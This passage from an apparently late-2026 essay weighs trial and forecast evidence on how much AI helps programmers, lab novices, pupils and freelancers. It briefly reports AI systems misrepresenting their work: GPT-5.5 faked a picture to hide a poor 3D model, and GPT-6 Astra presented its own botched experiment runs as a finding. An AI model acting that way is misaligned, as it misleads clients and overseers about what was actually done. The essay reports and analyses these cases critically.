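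METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

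Holding back a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The whole list takes 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 64 per cent. If the programmer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no saving.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

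Laboratory trials can test whether good advice is enough when someone has to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025.

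The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks in the trial, but even the most notable gap, 69 per cent against 55 per cent, could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

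So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it, overestimating both how well novices would do on their own and how much AI would help them.

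A modest benefit on one step can also disappear in a longer project. Suppose a project requires three tasks, and the chances of completing them are 55, 35 and 35 per cent. About 6.7 per cent of people would finish. If AI raises only the first chance, to 69 per cent, about 8.5 per cent would finish, or about one extra person in a group of 76.

Novices did far better with AI when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with language models were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four problem sets that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. In the Active Site laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier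 to learn a physical skill by watching someone do it.

### AI tutors

An AI tutor's effect depends on the pupil's effort, since a pupil who ignores a good explanation learns nothing from it. These trials measure learning with exams and school tests that the pupils take, so the scores reflect the AI's ability only indirectly.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of the company's AI model in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. The trial randomly assigned some of the classes to use Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.49. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

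Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries. Its figure is based on pupils there gaining only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a normal year, so it partly reflects how little they learn from ordinary lessons. Google tested its own product, but an outside company set and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used it. The pupils who were already good at maths gained most.

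*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The researchers randomly assigned some year groups to use Khan Academy, an online collection of exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial maths sessions. Those year groups gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as other researchers would expect from Khan Academy without the AI.

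Nearly all the pupils in Tennessee tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in two trials of an AI reading programme for younger children. Nearly half of the children working on their own never used it, although their schools had set aside time. Having adults sit with the children and encourage them increased use by a few minutes a week but didn't raise the children's achievement.

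The tutor may not have been the problem in Tennessee. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that college-age volunteers randomly assigned to AI or human tutoring for the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate study, improved equally. These volunteers had signed up for tutoring, whereas the Tennessee pupils had to decide in the middle of an exercise to ask for help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found the most encouraging results when AI help was part of a routine that made pupils master one kind of problem before moving on, though the gains were only marginally significant.

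In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), university lecturers designed AI tools for their own courses, and their students gained 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Most of the scores came from supervised paper exams.

But AI may harm learning if it does work that students need to do themselves. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment in which high-school pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that gave tutor-style guidance avoided the harm. So whether a model harms learning can depend on how a school sets it up.

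### The person in the middle

Much of this variation comes from the people using the AI. A good suggestion helps little if a programmer already knows the answer, a pupil who never asks gets no help at all, and a novice in the laboratory still has to carry out the suggestion correctly. Similar models therefore gave very different results depending on who used them and what was limiting that person. Predictions based only on the model's test scores would often have been badly wrong.

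These trials can't show how well an autonomous system would perform. It would not have to wait for a pupil to ask a question or for a programmer to read its code. Zhang's novices held back the models they were using, which suggests that trials of assistance can greatly understate what a model could do alone. But people also helped in these trials, since the programmers caught bad code before it went into their projects, and an AI without robots would need a person to do laboratory work. Researchers have tested autonomous systems mostly with benchmarks, where scores have risen steeply.

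The models in these trials are also out of date. The novices in the laboratory used models from the summer of 2025, and the companies had released better ones by the time the paper came out the following February. A disappointing result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the AI systems of late 2026, and weaker still about a superintelligence. A good result doesn't guarantee that later systems will do much better either, since people who ignore one model's advice may also ignore a better model's.

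Trials may also become harder to run as AI improves. Every trial needs a group that works without AI, and METR has already found that the people who benefit most from AI are the least willing to join that group. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning the tasks itself instead of letting programmers choose them.

Researchers could estimate marginal returns to intelligence more directly by giving similar groups models of different ability and keeping everything else the same. The 2025 persuasion experiments came closest to this, using models whose training computation differed by a factor of more than 10,000. The trials with programmers, novices and pupils mostly compared AI with no AI, so they can't show how much more a better model would have helped.

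## Earlier forecasts compared with what happened

The experts who predicted the results of the programming and laboratory trials expected AI to help far more than it did, but recent forecasts of AI's general progress have mostly been too low. Whether people overestimate AI depends partly on whether they are forecasting its capabilities, such as its score on a mathematics test, or its effects, such as changes in economic growth or unemployment.

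In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, famously predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1985 no machine could reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Their programs had just begun to prove theorems in logic, and they expected similar methods to work for the rest of human thinking. They had no measured trends to extrapolate, whereas forecasters today have many.

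### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. The forecasts came from superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and Todd himself.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 40 per cent by the end of 2025, 94 per cent by September 2026 |
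| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Longest test task, in human working time, that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 per cent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 per cent |
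| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most about both tests, so the typical forecaster missed by more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

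Todd's five misses in the same direction are closer to one wrong guess about the pace of AI than to five separate mistakes, so they don't necessarily show a deep habit of pessimism. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If progress had slowed again, the same forecasts would probably have looked too optimistic on most of these questions.

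Todd also admits to an error in arithmetic. Suppose a test score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in six months. Someone who adds two points every six months will predict 12 per cent after another two years, but if the score keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 64 per cent. Scores that start near zero often rise in a way closer to doubling until they approach 100 per cent.

AI companies sometimes train their models for particular tests, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares to drilling a pupil for a university entrance exam. A forecaster could therefore underestimate AI's test score by more than its general ability. Open problems in mathematics are a better check because nobody can train a model on answers that haven't been found.

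### Open problems in mathematics

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of maths problems with definite answers that a program can mark. In July 2025, when Epoch introduced a section of especially hard problems called Tier 4, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

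Todd had expected a wide gap between solving problems with known answers and making real discoveries. He gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem of the highest importance by December 2027. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each. The median answer was about 2054.

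Twenty-one months later, in September 2026, OpenAI published its solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the one about fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out.

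The researchers' median of 30 years left some chance of an early solution, about 4 per cent in the first 21 months if the chance is the same every year. But very few people put the odds much higher. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the advance in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

Since mathematics needs no slow experiments, forecasters may not have underestimated progress in other fields by as much.

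### How long a task AI can finish

METR, which ran the trials with programmers, also measures how long a task an AI system can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of computer tasks and times them, then gives the same tasks to a model and plots its success rate against the time the people took. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A stricter version uses 80 per cent success.

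*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time-horizon estimates. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days. By November it had found a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

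The individual estimates are rough. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little evidence of the limits of its ability.

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will replace workers, because a computer marks every task, the model never has to work with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have consequences. He also objects that the human times came from a small, unrepresentative group. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour task is one that a newcomer could finish in two hours, and that someone who knows the project might be much quicker.

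OpenAI and Google have since released figures on how often AI completes their own researchers' tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives these success rates at OpenAI for work without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

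Drawing a METR-style curve through each month's pair of figures gives a rough time horizon for real work. The horizon at 50 per cent success grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. At 80 per cent success, it grew only from about 13 minutes to 16.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates a task length of 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80 per cent success, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google. Up to about a tenfold gap could arise because a benchmark measures how long tasks take people who are new to the work. That would account for most of the difference at 50 per cent success but much less at 80 per cent.

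An AI that succeeds half the time on a two-hour job is useful to someone who checks its work. A manager who wants to leave it unsupervised can trust it only with jobs of about 15 minutes, and that limit has barely moved. The limit may be somewhat misleading, since researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build a superintelligence by about the end of 2027. Todd reports that the project later graded the scenario and concluded that events had moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At 80 per cent, events in September 2026 would match those the scenario places in late May 2026. The delay grows with time, so an event that the scenario places in December 2027 would happen around August 2028.

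The average combines forecasts that were too low with others that were far too high. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Naam finds that it overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could do by more than a hundredfold.

Forecasts of the speed of AI research are harder to grade. After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this several months ahead of the scenario and notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a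 speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

Anthropic's employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but progress sped up by far less. Either the employees overestimate the effect, as the programmers METR studied in 2025 did, or something other than their work now limits the pace of progress.

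### Growth, jobs and revenue

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The official US jobs report for November 2026 put unemployment at 4.0 per cent. Hiring had stalled, and the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people every month. The forecast runs until 2030 and could still come true, but the first 18 months give it little support.

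AI's effect on growth has been similarly modest. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Most of the forecasters Todd scored correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now.

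AI companies' revenue beat the forecasts by a wide margin, but at $100 billion a year it is only about a third of 1 per cent of US output, and some of it comes from customers abroad. The companies could therefore grow much faster than anyone expected without visibly changing the national figures. Even if their revenue tripled in each of the next two years, it would equal only about 3 per cent of US output. Customers may gain much more from AI than they pay for it, but those gains would show up in productivity figures only as companies put the AI to use.

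The revenue totals also depend on accounting. Axios reported that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI in September 2026 counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, and that OpenAI's own measure was about $20 billion lower. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's measure had hardly changed in the two months to the end of November.

### Freelance projects

Paid work tests AI's usefulness more directly than a benchmark of short problems, and researchers can measure AI's performance on it long before AI changes national statistics. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects in fields including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Most came from freelancers who had sold similar work online. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours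 and cost over $10,000.

An AI system receives the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Trained human judges compare the two results and give the AI's work one of three marks:

1. A reasonable client would reject it.
2. A reasonable client would accept it, and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work.
3. A reasonable client would accept it, and it is better than the professional's work.

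The *automation rate* is the share of projects that earn a 2 or a 3. In October 2025 the best system scored 2.5 per cent, or about six projects. In mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that scored 41.3 per cent, or about 100 projects.

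Part of the improvement by mid-2026 came from giving the models up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 a project, while the median professional charged $200.

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, but it was much too lenient, accepting 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a poor 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI systems still do badly. Forecasts that rely on AI-marked tests of complex work could therefore overstate progress.

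Projects that took people longer weren't harder for AI. Models took minutes to make some digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A model's time horizon on programming tasks is therefore a poor guide to its success at other kinds of work.

The index excludes physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It measures cognitive capability without most of the bottlenecks workers face away from the computer, so even a score of 100 per cent wouldn't show that AI could do a freelancer's whole job.

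### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026 Epoch gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about the same information as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account. It got one attempt at each task and no help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the results with a checklist of what they would expect from a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the items on average. A score of 100 would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over.

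*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, and none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI capability. A forecast of their usefulness based on that index would have missed this 17-point difference.

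The mistakes were often errors of judgement. In one task GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them so little room to answer that 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart with far too much in it, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphics to copy.

Models may be meeting the easy items first, so a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that AI is 65 per cent of the way to replacing anyone. Unlike this scale, the freelance index gives no credit for work that a client would reject. If Epoch had counted only finished tasks, all six models would have scored close to zero.

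Epoch did drop one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

### Why effects have trailed capability

Several explanations could account for the gap between AI's capabilities and its economic effect, and more than one could be true. The usual explanation is slow adoption. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Electricity is a good precedent, since factories took about four decades to get large gains from it. But companies have adopted AI faster than forecasters expected, and Epoch couldn't hand over its tasks even though it was eager to.

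Missing skills explain the evidence better. OpenAI's researchers have strong reasons to use AI, but agents there succeed at only 25 per cent of tasks that involve writing software to run finished models, compared with 79 per cent of those that involve monitoring training runs. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with gaps inside many tasks that are harder to describe than simple errors. Those gaps matter because a client can't use a building plan that is only mostly complete.

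Economists' models with two inputs show that bottlenecks would limit growth even if AI had every skill. The tests of paid work provide little evidence about this, because their designers removed tasks that depend on other people or the physical world. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further AI progress. But AI research happens mostly on computers, so it is one of the fields where outside bottlenecks should matter least.

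The gap could also be a delay that is about to end. Suppose a designer's project takes 11.5 hours by hand, checking an AI's attempt takes two hours, and a failed attempt saves no work. If AI succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time, trying it first takes 13.2 hours on average, which is longer than doing the project by hand. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent the average is 11.7 hours, and at 41.3 per cent it is 8.8. On these assumptions, AI only began to save time on such projects in the second half of 2026, so the savings should not be visible in the statistics yet. If the odds of success grew by the same factor in the next 13 months as in the last 13, the success rate would reach about 95 per cent and the average time would fall to 2.6 hours.

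That projection may fail, since the remaining projects could need skills that are slower to improve. Each explanation leads to different expectations for the end of 2028:

| Main cause of the gap | Tests on real work | The economy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Models meet the employee standard on most computer tasks | Average productivity barely rises, but companies built around AI pull far ahead of older rivals |
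| Missing skills | Models still fail at open-ended work, and people can leave them alone only for short tasks | People who check AI's work get modest gains, and few jobs disappear |
| Bottlenecks | Models meet the employee standard on most computer tasks | Software gets much cheaper, while drugs and buildings take about as long as before |
| A lag that will close | Models meet the standard on most tasks, and clients accept nearly all their freelance work | Productivity grows much faster than its usual 2 per cent or so a year, and junior office jobs become scarce |

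METR's trends also give a wide range of forecasts. From 27 hours, two more years of doubling every 196 days would bring the time horizon to about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. Doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 2,700 hours, well over a working year. Even a horizon that long, measured at 50 per cent success, would not show how long a task people could safely leave to the AI, a figure that has barely changed at OpenAI.

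If models pass nearly all of Epoch's tasks by 2028 and productivity still grows at its usual pace, missing skills will no longer be a good explanation for the lack of faster growth. Comparing new companies with old ones would then help to distinguish slow adoption from bottlenecks, because new companies have no old habits to change but still have to wait for things like clinical trial results.
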